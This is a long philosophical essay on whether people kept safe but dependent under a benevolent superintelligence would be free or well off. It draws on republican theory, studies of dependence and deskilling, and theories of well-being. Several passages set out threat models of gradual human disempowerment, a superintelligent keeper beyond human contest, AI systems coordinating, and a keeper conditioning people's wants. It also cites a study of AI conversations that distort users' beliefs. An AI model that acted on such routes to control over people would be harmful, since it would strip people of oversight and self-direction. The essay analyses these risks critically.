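Perhaps a superintelligence would take away a kind of freedom that nobody has ever had. Simpson argues for this with a story about a slave and three masters, any two of whom can interfere with him together, though none can alone. One master wants to interfere, but the other two refuse to help, so the slave plainly depends on the goodwill of those two. Simpson then supposes that all three are benevolent. The slave is safer, but he still does as he likes only because the masters jointly allow it, and he would still be wise to stay on good terms with them.

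Everyone who lives among other people is in a similar position. Simpson imagines a young Dalit, a member of India's most despised castes, drawing water from a well that upper-caste villagers also use. These villagers have sincerely given up their prejudice, but only their consciences stop them from attacking him together. The police could protect him, but they could also join forces against him. A group could overpower even a president or a general. So nobody is free if freedom requires that other people could never gang up on you.

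Lovett and Pettit (2019) maintain in *Preserving Republican Freedom* that the argument fails. Republicans could reply that only an agent can dominate, and that people who might form a gang but have not done so are not yet an agent with a will. The Dalit would then be free among his reformed neighbors, but people under a single superintelligence would not be. Freedom from domination also comes in degrees. Villagers who wanted to attack would have to find one another, agree on a plan and risk betrayal. A superintelligence would face none of these obstacles, so its arrival could make people much less free even if they were never perfectly free before.

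Simpson instead concludes that freedom has always depended partly on other people's virtue, which is more useful to defenders of a benevolent keeper. If the villagers' good character can help make the Dalit free, an AI's good character might do the same for its subjects. But virtuous villagers can restrain a neighbor who turns bad, while a lone superintelligence would have no one of comparable strength to restrain it.

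Niko Kolodny, another critic, thinks republicans have misidentified the wrong, which in his view is being another person's inferior. According to Pettit, Kolodny holds that only natural persons in a real relationship can be superior or inferior to one another, so nobody could be inferior to a collective body such as a company. By the same reasoning, nobody could be inferior to a machine, and living under one would not be degrading. The objection would still apply, however, if a few people gave the machine its orders. Pettit, by contrast, thinks any agent can be a master, whether or not it is a person.

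Kolodny's view fits a common reaction to the prospect of AI rule, which is to ask who owns the AI. It fits less well when a machine forbids someone to leave home, because that person seems to have a serious complaint even if no other person outranks them.

### Whether dependence makes people unhappy

These arguments concern freedom and justice, but an unfree person might still have a good life. Pettit allows that someone can live under another's power without knowing it. When they find out, they will realize that they were not fully free, but they need not conclude that they were unhappy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that reducing a master's power makes slaves freer without necessarily making them better off overall. Someone who regards government as a service that AI could provide would want evidence that dependence makes people's lives worse.

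Sparrow thought that people living at the mercy of a benevolent AI would try hard to please it, as pets do, and would find it hard to make plans while worrying about how it might react. This is plausible for people who feel uncertain about the AI, but less so for people who grew up trusting it and have never seen it interfere.

Spouses who rely on their partner's income are the nearest thing to a large population of kept adults. *She Left, He Left* (Sayer, England and colleagues, 2011) used American surveys to examine how wives' jobs affected divorce. Having a job made a wife more likely to leave if she was less satisfied with her marriage than average, but made no difference if she was more satisfied. This is what one would expect if having her own money makes it easier for an unhappy wife to leave but gives a happy one no reason to.

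The evidence is less clear than this pattern suggests. Killewald (2016), in *Money, Work, and Marital Stability*, pointed out that a wife's job affects more than her ability to leave. For example, it adds to the household's income and may cause quarrels over housework. Killewald therefore estimated how well each wife could expect to live after a divorce, based on the finances of similar women who had divorced. Among 6,309 American couples, of whom 1,684 split up, wives with better financial prospects after divorce were no more likely to divorce. In marriages formed after 1975, the risk of divorce was higher when the husband had no full-time job.

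Lack of money may therefore keep fewer women in bad marriages than people tend to assume. But the number who leave doesn't fully measure the value of being able to leave. A husband might treat his wife better if she could leave, even if she never does, just as Pettit's employee speaks more freely once her boss can't fire her for it.

Chan and colleagues also cite a finding that married men who depend entirely on their wife's income suffer more psychological distress than men in couples where both earn about the same. Dependence may be the cause, but so may breaking the norm that a husband should provide. The unemployed men who felt better at retirement age show how much such norms can hurt. If everyone depended on machines, nobody would be breaking that norm.

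The risk of dependence is easier to see when the arrangement ends. Lin and Brown (2022), in *The Economic Consequences of Gray Divorce for Women and Men*, followed older Americans between 2004 and 2014. After a divorce past age fifty, women's standard of living fell by 45 percent and men's by 21 percent, and both lost about half their wealth. Women recovered only if they found a new partner, which few did.

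German women lose almost as much. According to *Gender Differences in the Consequences of Divorce*, their household income, adjusted for family size, falls by about 40 percent in the year of a divorce, while their former husbands' rises by about 5 percent. The share of women in poverty rises from roughly 7 percent to almost 45 percent, though their incomes partly recover later. Dependence does not explain all of this, since two households cost more than one and mothers often keep the children. The losses are also weak evidence of how these women felt while they were married.

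### Gulf citizens before and after the oil price fell

Whole populations have depended on a generous provider too. In 2001 most of the Gulf states employed more than 60 percent of their working citizens in the public sector, and in the United Arab Emirates the share reached 90 percent. The jobs were secure and well paid, with a light workload. Chan and colleagues report that public employees in Arab countries are happier and more satisfied with their lives than private-sector employees. Many young Gulf citizens chose to stay unemployed while they waited for a government post.

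So dependence on the state did not make these public employees miserable, at least while the money lasted. But the comparison is with private employees who had worse pay and conditions, so it can't show how the public employees would have felt in equally good jobs that no ruler could take away. They also weren't idle, since they had at least some work to do.

After the price of oil crashed in 2014, governments tried to move citizens into private jobs. This was difficult because people were used to higher wages than private employers offered, and many lacked the skills those employers wanted. Governments also cut subsidies on necessities. When citizens objected, the authorities often restricted public debate and increased repression. The episode shows how weak the citizens' position was, but Chan and colleagues cite no survey that followed the same people's happiness through these years, so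 we can't tell from it how much worse they felt.

These citizens had depended for decades on a generous provider, and they had little reason to notice that its power was unchecked until it ran short of money. A machine economy might never run short, but its keeper could change how it treated people for other reasons, and those people would have had even less practice at bargaining.

The argument that dependence harms well-being is therefore weaker than the argument that it is unjust. Dependence leaves people very vulnerable, but researchers have not shown that it makes them unhappy while a kind provider continues to support them.

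### How a way out can close slowly

Sparrow imagined a superintelligence that already had overwhelming power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could also lose their independence bit by bit, without any machine seizing control. Economies and governments serve ordinary people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does these jobs better and more cheaply, each employer and ministry has a good reason to use it, and those that refuse fall behind their competitors. As institutions need people less, they have less reason to respond to what people want. People could still vote, but they would have lost the leverage that strikes and taxes gave them.

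The losses would reinforce one another. A government that drew its revenue from automated companies would give them more attention, and they could use their influence to loosen the laws that restrained them. Nobody would have decided to give up control, so there might be no obvious moment to object.

The main question is whether institutions treat people well only because they need them. Rich countries pay pensions to retired people who will never work again, which suggests that law and sympathy also matter. But retirees can vote, and the workers who pay for their pensions expect to need pensions themselves. Gulf rulers were generous for decades to citizens whose taxes they did not need, then turned harsher when generosity became expensive. That history fits fairly well with the idea that good treatment depends on being needed, although many governments that do depend on taxes have been harsh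 too.

An exit also requires people who know how to do things without the keeper. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines doctors at four Polish centers that had introduced AI to help spot growths in the bowel. The doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of examinations before AI was introduced, and in 22.4 percent of the examinations they did without it afterward. The two groups of patients may have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for, but a drop of six percentage points among experienced doctors is worrying.

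People who learn a skill with AI may never fully acquire it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with an unfamiliar software library, and let half of them use an AI assistant. On a quiz afterward, those who had used AI scored an average of 50 percent, and the others 67 percent. Programmers who asked the assistant to explain things learned more than those who let it write the code. Both studies concern narrow skills, and people have safely forgotten many others, such as how to shoe a horse. The danger is forgetting the skills people would need to supervise the keeper or to live without it.

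People can also hand over their judgment. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is a study from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. It used automated methods to sort about 1.5 million conversations with Claude by how likely each was to reduce a person's control over their own life. About one in 1,300 had a severe potential to distort the person's beliefs about reality, about one in 2,100 their value judgments, and about one in 6,000 their actions. An example of a distorted action is sending a partner a message exactly as Claude wrote it and regretting it later.

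These rates are low, and they measure potential harm, which the researchers could seldom confirm. But a service that handled a hundred million conversations a day would have about 77,000 of the first kind. Users also tended to rate such conversations higher than ordinary ones, so a company that trained its models only to please people could make the problem worse, and the people affected might not complain.

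### Keeping a keeper in check

Republicans have long designed limits on rulers. Pettit wants officials to work under the rule of law and face regular elections. He also wants citizens to be able to challenge particular decisions in the courts, the media and the streets. For private relationships, he recommends laws that let spouses divorce and workers form unions, so that the weaker party can leave or push back.

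This is hard to apply to AI because people can contest only what they can understand. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) argues that unelected bodies are acceptable today, to the extent that they are, because their overseers are capable enough to monitor and overrule them. A parliament can question a central banker and follow most of the answer. If the keeper's power comes from being far more intelligent than everyone else, replacing officials or rewriting mandates will not remove it. The paper concludes that nobody yet knows what contesting such an agent's decisions would mean.

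Exit may be easier to preserve than understanding, as long as people start early. A society could make income a legal right instead of a favor, and it could keep enough doctors, engineers and farmers in practice to manage without AI. But if AI helps doctors find cancers, some patients will suffer when doctors work without it to maintain their skills. How much practice is worth that harm depends on how likely people are ever to need the exit, so the argument returns to the odds that Carter and Kramer care about.

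If power were divided among several AI systems with different owners, no single system could do as it pleased. Republicans since Rome have favored divided government for the same reason. But the systems could combine, just as any two of Simpson's three masters can together do what none can do alone. AI systems that share a design might coordinate more easily than human conspirators, who find it hard to trust one another.

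Companies can also try to build respect for people's independence into their AI. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that describes how its models should behave. The version announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) makes human agency one of five values, alongside faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, and care. Faithfulness to human intent is the foundation, so the models should serve what people value, within firm limits that OpenAI sets and subject to human oversight.

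A model that followed this guidance would be a better keeper than Williamson's robots, because it would ordinarily treat a person's instructions as the clearest sign of what that person values. But OpenAI wrote the document and can rewrite it, so a republican would say that the model's users depend on the company's goodwill. At present they can switch to a competitor if they dislike the changes.

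## Whether contented people can be badly off

If surveys one day showed that people kept by machines were as satisfied as most retirees are now, a defender of the arrangement could argue that no one had grounds for complaint. Pettit would answer that these people are unfree, but he allows that unfree people may still have good lives. Whether theirs are good depends on what makes a life go well for the person living it. Philosophers call this well-being and disagree about what it consists of.

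### Four theories and one cheerful woman

Nora is a hypothetical forty-year-old woman. Machines have fed, housed and protected her since she was born, and she cannot leave their care. She spends her mornings in the garden and her afternoons watching serials with two close friends. Nobody depends on anything she does. As a girl she had a gift for the cello, but she quit after a few months because practicing was tedious, and she has never missed it. She is cheerful almost every day and has everything she wants.

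Hedonists believe that well-being is the balance of pleasure over pain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* explains Jeremy Bentham's version, in which the value of a pleasure depends on how long and intense it is. Nora's days contain plenty of mild pleasure and hardly any pain, so Bentham would say that her life is going well. In his view, her idleness and confinement would make her life worse only if they made her feel worse.

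Bentham's arithmetic implies that an oyster that lived long enough would have a better life than a human. If a human has 100 units of pleasure a year for eighty years, and an oyster has one unit a year, the oyster's life would be better once it had lived for more than 8,000 years. Many people reject this conclusion, and John Stuart Mill tried to avoid it by arguing that pleasures also differ in quality, so that the pleasure of reading Shakespeare is better than any amount of basic animal pleasure. His evidence was that people who know both kinds prefer the higher one, and he concluded that it is better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied. Mill could therefore call himself a hedonist and still think Nora was missing a great deal. But many critics think he had stopped being a hedonist, because if Shakespeare is better without being more pleasant, something other than pleasantness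 must make it better.

Desire theorists think people do well when they get what they want. Nora does, so on the simplest version of the theory her life is excellent. But desire theorists have good reason to complicate that version. *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (Heathwood 2014) describes an example from Derek Parfit, in which he offers you an addictive drug and a free lifetime supply. You would wake every morning with a powerful desire for the drug and satisfy it at once. If well-being were just the total of satisfied desires, you should accept, but Parfit thought few people would. He preferred to count people's desires about their lives as a whole, and most people don't want the life of an addict.

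Desires about a whole life can rest on ignorance, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an orphan who has trained as a monk since early childhood. Offered work outside the monastery as a cook or a gardener, he stays because he has no idea what those lives are like. Many desire theorists therefore ask what a person would want if they knew all the relevant facts. Nora is like the monk. If she would want to be a cellist once she vividly understood what it is like to play well, she is missing out on something even though she is content now.

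It doesn't follow that the machines should give Nora a cello. James Griffin pointed out that giving people caviar before they have acquired the taste does them no favor, even if their better-informed selves would love it. Some desire theorists respond by asking what Nora's fully informed self would want for Nora as she is now. That self might want her to have a patient teacher, or to be left in the garden.

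Objective list theorists hold that some things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Typical lists include friendship, knowledge, achievement and autonomy, and many also include pleasure. Nora has friends and enjoys herself, but she has achieved little and decides little, so her life is good in some ways and poor in others. Perfectionists, such as Thomas Hurka, explain why things belong on the list by arguing that a good life develops the capacities central to human nature, like reasoning and carrying out difficult plans. They would judge Nora most harshly, and a strict perfectionist would count her cheerfulness in her favor only if it came from using her abilities.

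The theories differ on a version of the story in which Nora takes up the cello again at a friend's urging, practices hard and becomes very good, but enjoys her days slightly less than before.

| Theory | Nora in the garden | Nora with the cello |
|---|---|---|
| Bentham's hedonism | Good | Slightly worse, because she has less pleasure |
| Simple desire theory | Good | No better unless she wants to play |
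| Informed desire theory | Depends on what she would want if she knew more | Better if she has come to want what an informed Nora would want |
| Objective list | Mixed | Better if the achievement outweighs the lost enjoyment |
| Perfectionism | Poor | Better |

Objective theories strike many people as elitist, since they let a philosopher tell a happy woman that she is doing badly. Defenders can reply that an elitist theory may still be true, or they can compromise by holding that achievement benefits people only if they want or enjoy it. Compulsory cello lessons would then do Nora no good if she hated them, but she would still be worse off than a woman who loved playing.

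Academic philosophers lean toward the objective theories. In the 2020 poll reported in PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 53 percent of the 967 who answered favored an objective list, 19 percent desire satisfaction and 13 percent hedonism. The usual reason for rejecting hedonism is a thought experiment that has proved much less reliable than philosophers once assumed.

### The experience machine

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they wanted. They would float in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains, feeling as if they were writing a great novel or making a friend, and would believe it was real. Nozick thought plugging in would be a mistake. He said people want to do certain things, not only feel as if they were doing them, and want to be a certain kind of person. He also objected that the machine would limit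 them to a man-made reality.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* explains why his argument works best as an inference to the best explanation.

1. If only feelings matter to well-being, a person with an average life would be better off in the machine.
2. Most people would refuse to enter, even if nobody outside needed them.
3. The best explanation for their refusal is that something besides feelings is good for them.
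4. So well-being does not depend on feelings alone.

In the poll of 1,642 philosophers, 77 percent said they would not enter the machine, and 13 percent said they would. The third step is the weak one, because people may refuse for other reasons. Some don't trust the machine to work, though Nozick says it does. Others think of their children, or dislike giving up the life they know. Psychologists use the term "status quo bias" for an unreasonable preference for the way things already are.

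In 2010, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested for this bias by reversing the offer. He asked undergraduates to imagine learning that they had spent their whole lives inside a machine, and asked whether they wanted to leave it. The Chronicle of Higher Education reports that he told one group nothing about their real lives, another that they were really inmates of a maximum-security prison, and a third that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

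De Brigard's scenarios make the machine the status quo, so they do not remove status quo bias. Dan Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, therefore tried to weaken the bias in both directions. He gave first-year students in marketing and philosophy either Nozick's original scenario or a new one about a stranger named Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality. Boris enjoyed his time in the machine far more and must now choose permanently between the two. The students had to say which choice would be best for Boris himself, ignoring his family and society.

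Rowland (2017) objected in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* that Boris was choosing between a very pleasant life and a much less pleasant one. People could think that reality matters and still advise him to choose the machine, just as someone who values honesty might lie to escape torture. Rowland rewrote the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way, and presented it to people recruited online.

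Finally, entering or leaving a machine may mean losing everyone you know. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, asked Americans whether they should, for their own sake, accept a place in a machine. In one version, their family and friends had already entered machines of their own and would have no further contact with them.

| Scenario | People asked | Chose reality |
|---|---|---|
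| Nozick's original offer (Weijers) | 79 | 84% |
| Already in the machine, real life unknown (De Brigard) | 24 | 54% |
| Already in the machine, really in prison (De Brigard) | 24 | 13% |
| Already in the machine, really rich in Monaco (De Brigard) | 24 | 50% |
| Boris, happier in the machine (Weijers) | 82 | about 45% |
| Boris, equally happy either way (Rowland) | 81 | 90% |
| A place in the machine, family and friends outside (Weijers) | 140 | 58% |
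| A place in the machine, family and friends already in their own (Weijers) | 101 | 32% |

Whether most people choose reality depends on the life they start from, which would not be so if contact with reality outweighed any amount of pleasure. With 24 people in each of De Brigard's groups, the gap between 54 and 50 percent choosing reality is a single student, but the drop to 13 percent among those who would wake up in prison is too large to dismiss. Weijers also traced how the original majority for reality disappeared. Removing distractions from the story raised support for the machine by about 16 percentage points, choosing for a stranger added about 12 more, and saying that the stranger had already spent half his life inside added about another 12.

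But these results don't show that hedonism is true either. About 45 percent of Weijers's students thought that Boris would do better in reality even though he would enjoy it far less, which no hedonist should think. Rowland notes that De Brigard's figures also suggest that students valued reality as well as pleasure, because they were more willing to leave the machine for a pleasant reality than for a miserable one.

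Rowland's own 90 percent shows only that most people think reality may matter, not how much happiness they would give up for it. When both lives are equally happy, choosing reality means giving up no happiness, so even someone who is nearly certain that only pleasure matters should choose it in case reality matters too. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also faults the study for not letting people answer that the two lives were equally good. But Rowland asked participants to explain their choice, and only one of the 73 who chose reality said that it made no difference.

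The experiments support only part of Nozick's conclusion. Many people think that something besides feelings contributes to a good life, but the experiments don't support the idea that it outweighs a large gain in happiness. Weijers concludes that his fairest scenario gives no strong evidence for or against theories on which only mental states matter. Philosophers also can't claim that their training makes their reactions more trustworthy. In a study by Guido Löhr, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 46 percent of the philosophers who chose reality had ignored or misread some feature of the scenario, compared with 39 percent of other people.

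Nora's situation also differs from the machine because her friends are real and she knows who looks after her. Hindriks and Douven (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine*, tested something closer to her case by replacing the machine with a pill that makes people feel wonderful without hiding the world from them. The share who accepted rose from 29 to 53 percent. Nozick's remark about wanting to do things is the part of his argument that still applies to Nora, because she does very little. But the surveys mostly tested a choice between reality and illusion, so they don't show how many people would agree that a real but idle life lacks something important.

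De Brigard thinks that people mainly want to keep the life they have, a view he defends again in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025). If he is right, Nora and people today would recoil from each other's lives, and neither reaction is good evidence about which life is better. Nebel argues in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* that attachment to existing things of value can be fully rational. Someone who stays in the machine because of the people she has loved there, or thinks she has, need not be making a mistake. But her choice would show only that she had reason to stay, and someone who started elsewhere might have equally good reason to stay there.

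### Wanting only what one can get

In the fable, a hungry fox who cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour, though he would still be better off with them. Jon Elster used the fable in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to attack the idea that a good policy is simply one that satisfies people's wants. If wants adjusted completely to circumstances, any policy would satisfy them, so a government that cared only about satisfying them would have no reason to choose one policy over another.

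Stoics and Buddhists also teach people to want less, but deliberately and for reasons they can state. The fox's wants change without his noticing, and he ends up with a false belief about the grapes. The cello was always available to Nora, so her indifference to it is not sour grapes, though it may be laziness. Her lack of interest in leaving, or in having a say over how the machines run things, looks much more suspicious, because she could never have done either.

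The economist Amartya Sen worried that badly deprived people adapt to their circumstances. He cited a 1944 survey from Singur, near Calcutta, taken the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers described their health as bad or indifferent, but only about 2.5 percent of the widows did. Sen thought the widows had learned to expect very little for themselves, not that they were so much healthier.

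In *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, Martha Nussbaum (2001) concludes that some existing preferences are a bad basis for social policy. She proposes judging a society by a list of central capabilities, the things people are actually able to do and be, whether or not they ask for them. In one of her examples, women in a desert region of Andhra Pradesh were severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water, but apparently felt no anger about this until a government program told them about their rights and their health.

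In both cases, an outsider can check the women's contentment against something nearly everyone agrees is bad, such as hunger or disease. Nora is well fed and healthy, so the only things she might have stopped wanting are achievement, independence and political power. Someone who thinks these are essential to a good life will say she has adapted to deprivation, as the Singur widows did, while a hedonist will say she has been spared some pointless longings. The idea of adaptive preferences therefore can't settle whether she is badly off, because we need a view about what is good for her before we can say that her preferences have adapted to something bad.

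Berlin's example of a slave who has taught himself to want nothing his master forbids has the same limitation. It shows that contentment is different from freedom, but Berlin granted that learning to want only what you can have may make you happier or more secure. Another argument is needed to show that contentment is also different from well-being.

Nobody trained the fox in the fable to dislike grapes, but the World State in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932) breeds and conditions its citizens to like the jobs and amusements it has planned for them. It also gives them a drug, soma, for any sadness that remains. The danger is that a keeper that wanted contented subjects could shape their wants in the same way. That might be easier than giving them what they would otherwise have wanted, and surveys would show the same contentment in either case.

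Nobody chooses the upbringing that first shapes their wants, and parents and schools can deliberately instill a love of hard work or independence. So the conditioning of Huxley's citizens doesn't by itself prove that they live badly, though many readers think it does. The World State differs from an ordinary upbringing because it narrows what people are able to want. Its citizens could hardly change their minds at fifty, and Cochrane thought the ability to do so gives people an interest in liberty even when they are content.

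### Who may say that a happy person is mistaken

Nora might reply that she knows her own life better than any philosopher does, and that people who call others' happiness false have often gone on to order them about. This is a good reason not to interfere with her, but it doesn't show that she is well off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a theory of well-being has no direct moral implications. Someone can hold a highly elitist view of the good life and still think that nobody may force it on anyone, and some scholars read Mill roughly this way.

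The separation is harder to maintain in politics. *Well-being, preference formation and the danger of paternalism* warns that when desire theorists respond to adaptation by setting stricter standards for which desires count, they make it easier for governments to override people's actual desires. The paper adds that highly idealized preferences cannot guide a planner in practice. Sen and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein instead favor democratic deliberation, in which people examine their preferences together. This would help Nora only if her deliberations could change something.

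The objection to paternalism also applies to Nora's keeper. Williamson's robots overrode people's wishes for their own good, and a keeper that conditioned people to be content would be more paternalistic than any critic who only told them what they were missing. Someone who defends Nora's contentment because people should judge for themselves should also insist that she have the means to judge.

Philosophers have suggested several ways to find out whether a preference is distorted, and the least intrusive is to give people information. The women in Andhra Pradesh changed their attitude when they learned more, which suggests that their earlier acceptance was not a settled choice. But facts may not convey what an unfamiliar life is like, and Nora could read a lot about string quartets without wanting to join one. People may also keep a very odd preference after they are informed. John Rawls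 imagined a brilliant person whose chief aim is to count blades of grass. Some philosophers accept that if such a person is fully informed and not psychologically disturbed, counting grass is the best life for them.

Requiring experience of the alternatives is more demanding. Mill relied on such experience when he asked people who knew both higher and lower pleasures to judge between them. For Nora, it would mean letting her play seriously for some years, or live outside the keeper's care, before she chose. The trial would have to be long, because someone raised in comfort might hate the first months of independence and come to value it later. But it might also change her so much that we could learn little from her verdict about whether her earlier life had been good for her as she was then.

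Mill also recognized the difficulty that some people who have enjoyed higher pleasures abandon them for lower ones. He explained this by comparing the capacity for nobler feelings to a tender plant that dies without nourishment. His explanation is plausible, and it fits Wollstonecraft's fear that comfort stunts character. But it lets Mill dismiss any experienced judge who prefers the garden by saying that the judge has lost the ability to appreciate the cello. A fair test would need some evidence of lost ability besides the preference itself.

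A third proposal is to give people a real chance to leave and see who goes. Its great advantage is that nobody has to decide which of Nora's wants are genuine. If she left, we would learn that her contentment had been shallower than it seemed. If she stayed, we would learn less, because De Brigard's students also tended to stay in whatever situation they imagined they were already in. The test would be more informative if people raised outside could also try the kept life. If most people from both groups eventually chose to live under the keeper, habit could not explain the result.

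If Nora could leave and live acceptably elsewhere, she would no longer be a pampered prisoner, whether or not she left. So offering her a real exit, which could give the best evidence that she was content with confinement, would also end the confinement.

### What high satisfaction scores can settle

Many critics of a safe and idle life predict that it would make people miserable. Good surveys could refute that prediction if people answered honestly. They might not if, like the main character in Williamson's story, they thought it dangerous to seem unhappy. The right survey also depends on the theory of well-being. A hedonist needs records of people's moods over many days. A life satisfaction rating suits a theory based on people's desires about their whole lives, since it roughly measures how far they think those desires have come true.

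Neither kind of survey could settle the question for someone who believes that achievement or self-direction is good in itself. To judge lives by that standard, researchers would have to look at what people could make, understand and decide. They could do this without asking whether anyone was satisfied, much as a doctor could have examined the widows of Singur without asking how they felt. High survey scores would still matter to most objective list theorists, who count enjoyment as one good among several, but enjoyment could make up for missing goods only if it had enough weight.

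Comparing life ratings between societies takes more care, because people who have never heard of anyone governing their own country may judge their lives by a lower standard. This problem affects reports of mood less, so a hedonist could trust mood surveys of a kept population more than a desire theorist could trust its life ratings.

Low scores are easier to interpret than high ones. People's wants tend to adjust to what they can get, so if many people were still unhappy after a lifetime in the keeper's care, something would probably be wrong, and all four theories could explain what. High scores would be most convincing from people who had lived both ways for years and could still change their minds. If they rated the kept life higher, a critic would have to argue that they were wrong about lives they had experienced themselves. The critic would not have to argue this if the same scores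 came from people who had never known anything else.

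## What people could do when they are not needed

If machines ran the world, people could stay busy fairly easily but would find it much harder to stay needed. A woman who took up the cello again would have plenty to do, but nobody would need her to play. A bedridden grandmother, by contrast, may do nothing all day and still be the only person who can settle the family's quarrels.

### When hobbies lose their point too

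In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what people would live for in a "solved world", where superintelligence has arrived safely and people have used it well. Human effort would serve no practical purpose, a condition he calls post-instrumental. In a 2024 review, also titled *Deep Utopia*, the philosopher Matthew Hammerton explains that Bostrom distinguishes two kinds of redundancy.

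Shallow redundancy means that machines do all the jobs. Bostrom thinks people could cope with this by developing a leisure culture, which would teach them to enjoy art, sport, nature, food and conversation. Many retired people already live roughly this way.

Under deep redundancy, machines also remove the reasons for most of what people do in their free time. Someone who jogs to stay fit could have tiny robots condition their body overnight. Someone learning Italian could have an AI edit the language into their brain. A shopper could leave the choice to a system that knew their taste better than they did. Parents might find that a robot raised children better than they could.

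Deep redundancy threatens only what people do for a result. Someone who jogs purely because they love the park at dawn would lose nothing. But most joggers run for both pleasure and health, and on a wet morning they may go out only for their health. Hsee's volunteers tended to stay put when they had no excuse to walk, and people might similarly drop many things they enjoy once nothing required them.

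Bostrom is still fairly optimistic. According to Hammerton, he thinks immense pleasure and experiences of great beauty might make up for a lack of meaning. AI could also set people engaging tasks, which Bostrom calls artificial purpose. And people could love and appreciate what is good even if they could no longer add to it. This last suggestion conflicts with the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory that a meaningful life has to produce something of value. Bostrom asks why appreciation is not enough. Few people would call a devoted music lover's life empty because she never composed anything, although most music lovers also do other things that somebody needs.

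Hammerton objects that Bostrom never explains how to weigh these goods against each other, so we can't tell whether the pleasures would compensate for the lost meaning. Altering people's minds wouldn't settle it either. Bostrom describes a character from Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994) who is never bored because he has rewired his brain to delight in carving chair legs. His life is still extremely boring, since he has carved hundreds of thousands of them.

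Another review, Arena Magazine's *A Solved World*, mentions that people could also find purpose in making the universe more interesting, seeking enchantment, or honoring the traditions of their elders. They could also receive the "gift of purpose" from a friend who wants them, personally, to do something. According to a third review, *Deep Utopia* (2024) on the Bayesian Investor blog, much of the book is about finding purpose in such dealings between people. The reviewer thinks Bostrom should have made more of Eastern traditions that discourage attachment to purpose. On that view, the wish to be needed is a habit to unlearn, though monks usually unlearn it through years of demanding practice, which is itself an occupation.

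Tradition and the gift of purpose are the most promising items on Bostrom's list, because in both it matters who does the activity. If a mother wants a birthday cake baked by her six-year-old daughter, a machine cannot provide it, even though it can bake a better cake.

### The grasshopper's utopia

Bernard Suits, a philosopher of sport, rewrote another of Aesop's fables in *The Grasshopper* (1978). In the original, the grasshopper plays all summer, stores no food and dies in winter, a fate meant to seem deserved. Suits makes him a wise teacher who defends a life of play.

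The book is famous for defining game-playing as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". In *Reconsidering The Grasshopper*, Liam Mitchell says he thinks scholars quote this definition too often without reading the rest. In the full definition, a player tries to bring about a result that can be described without mentioning the game, such as a ball being in a hole. The rules forbid the most efficient way of doing this, which in golf would be to carry the ball to the hole and drop it in. The player accepts the rules because they make the game possible.

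Suits argued from this definition to a claim about the ideal life, roughly as follows.

1. In utopia, machines provide everything people need.
2. So nobody has to do anything in order to get something else.
3. People would eventually tire of traveling, talking and lying on beaches, and would want something to do.
4. Anything difficult they then did would be an unnecessary obstacle that they had chosen to overcome.
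5. So they would spend their time playing games.

Games in this sense include much that we now call work. Suits's utopians build houses by hand and do scientific research for the challenge. But the argument doesn't show that games would fill all of an ideal life. Dancing at a wedding or sitting with a sick friend isn't an attempt to overcome an obstacle, and people might not tire of such things.

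The philosopher Christopher Yorke poses a dilemma for Suits. If the games of utopia are like ours, they seem too slight to fill an endless life, but if they are very different, we can't know whether we would want to play them. The first problem is less worrying for people who live to ninety, since many have kept enjoying chess or gardening to that age.

Suits himself foresaw that people might not be content with a life of games. Near the end of his book, the utopians decide that "if their lives were merely games, then those lives were scarcely worth living". They persuade themselves that houses built by people are more valuable than houses built by computers, outlaw the computers, and eventually come to believe that carpentry is a vital task. Mitchell reads the story as an invitation to ask why we rank work above play, and admits that he has puzzled over it a dozen times. Whatever Suits intended,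 it is an awkward ending for a defense of games, because his utopians have everything except the belief that someone needs what they make, and they deceive themselves to get it back.

### Withdrawing from the world of work

*In Defence of the Post-Work Future* (2019), by the legal philosopher John Danaher, argues that people could live well by playing games, without deceiving themselves. Danaher begins with the *hikikomori*, about half a million young Japanese who have shut themselves away at home. He thinks withdrawing from economic life is reasonable, though he does not recommend their isolation. Even people who like their jobs, he argues, work within a system that subjects employees to their bosses' power and takes up more and more of their time.

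However, machines that could replace clerks would probably also replace people in science and charity, where many find the most meaning. Danaher once hoped people could keep up with machines by merging with technology. He later came to think this might be impossible, and that if it worked, it might force everyone back into the working world he wanted to escape.

He proposes that people let the machines produce useful results and spend their own time on family, friends and games. He adds to Suits's definition that a game must be trivial, meaning it serves no higher purpose. The skills, friendships and disappointments in it can still be real.

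Danaher's most persuasive argument is about craft. A cabinetmaker finds fulfillment in mastering a difficult skill but has to cut corners when customers want cheap tables. Without economic pressure, such people could work as well as they knew how. This seems right about some crafts, but it overlooks what customers contribute by using the work. A cabinetmaker may find it harder to care whether a chair's joints hold if nobody will sit on it.

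Danaher also borrows from the philosopher Hannah Arendt, who valued creative action among other people above the endless labor of staying alive. Games allow such action because players invent moves before an audience. He puts little weight on this argument, since it will appeal only to people who accept Arendt's ranking.

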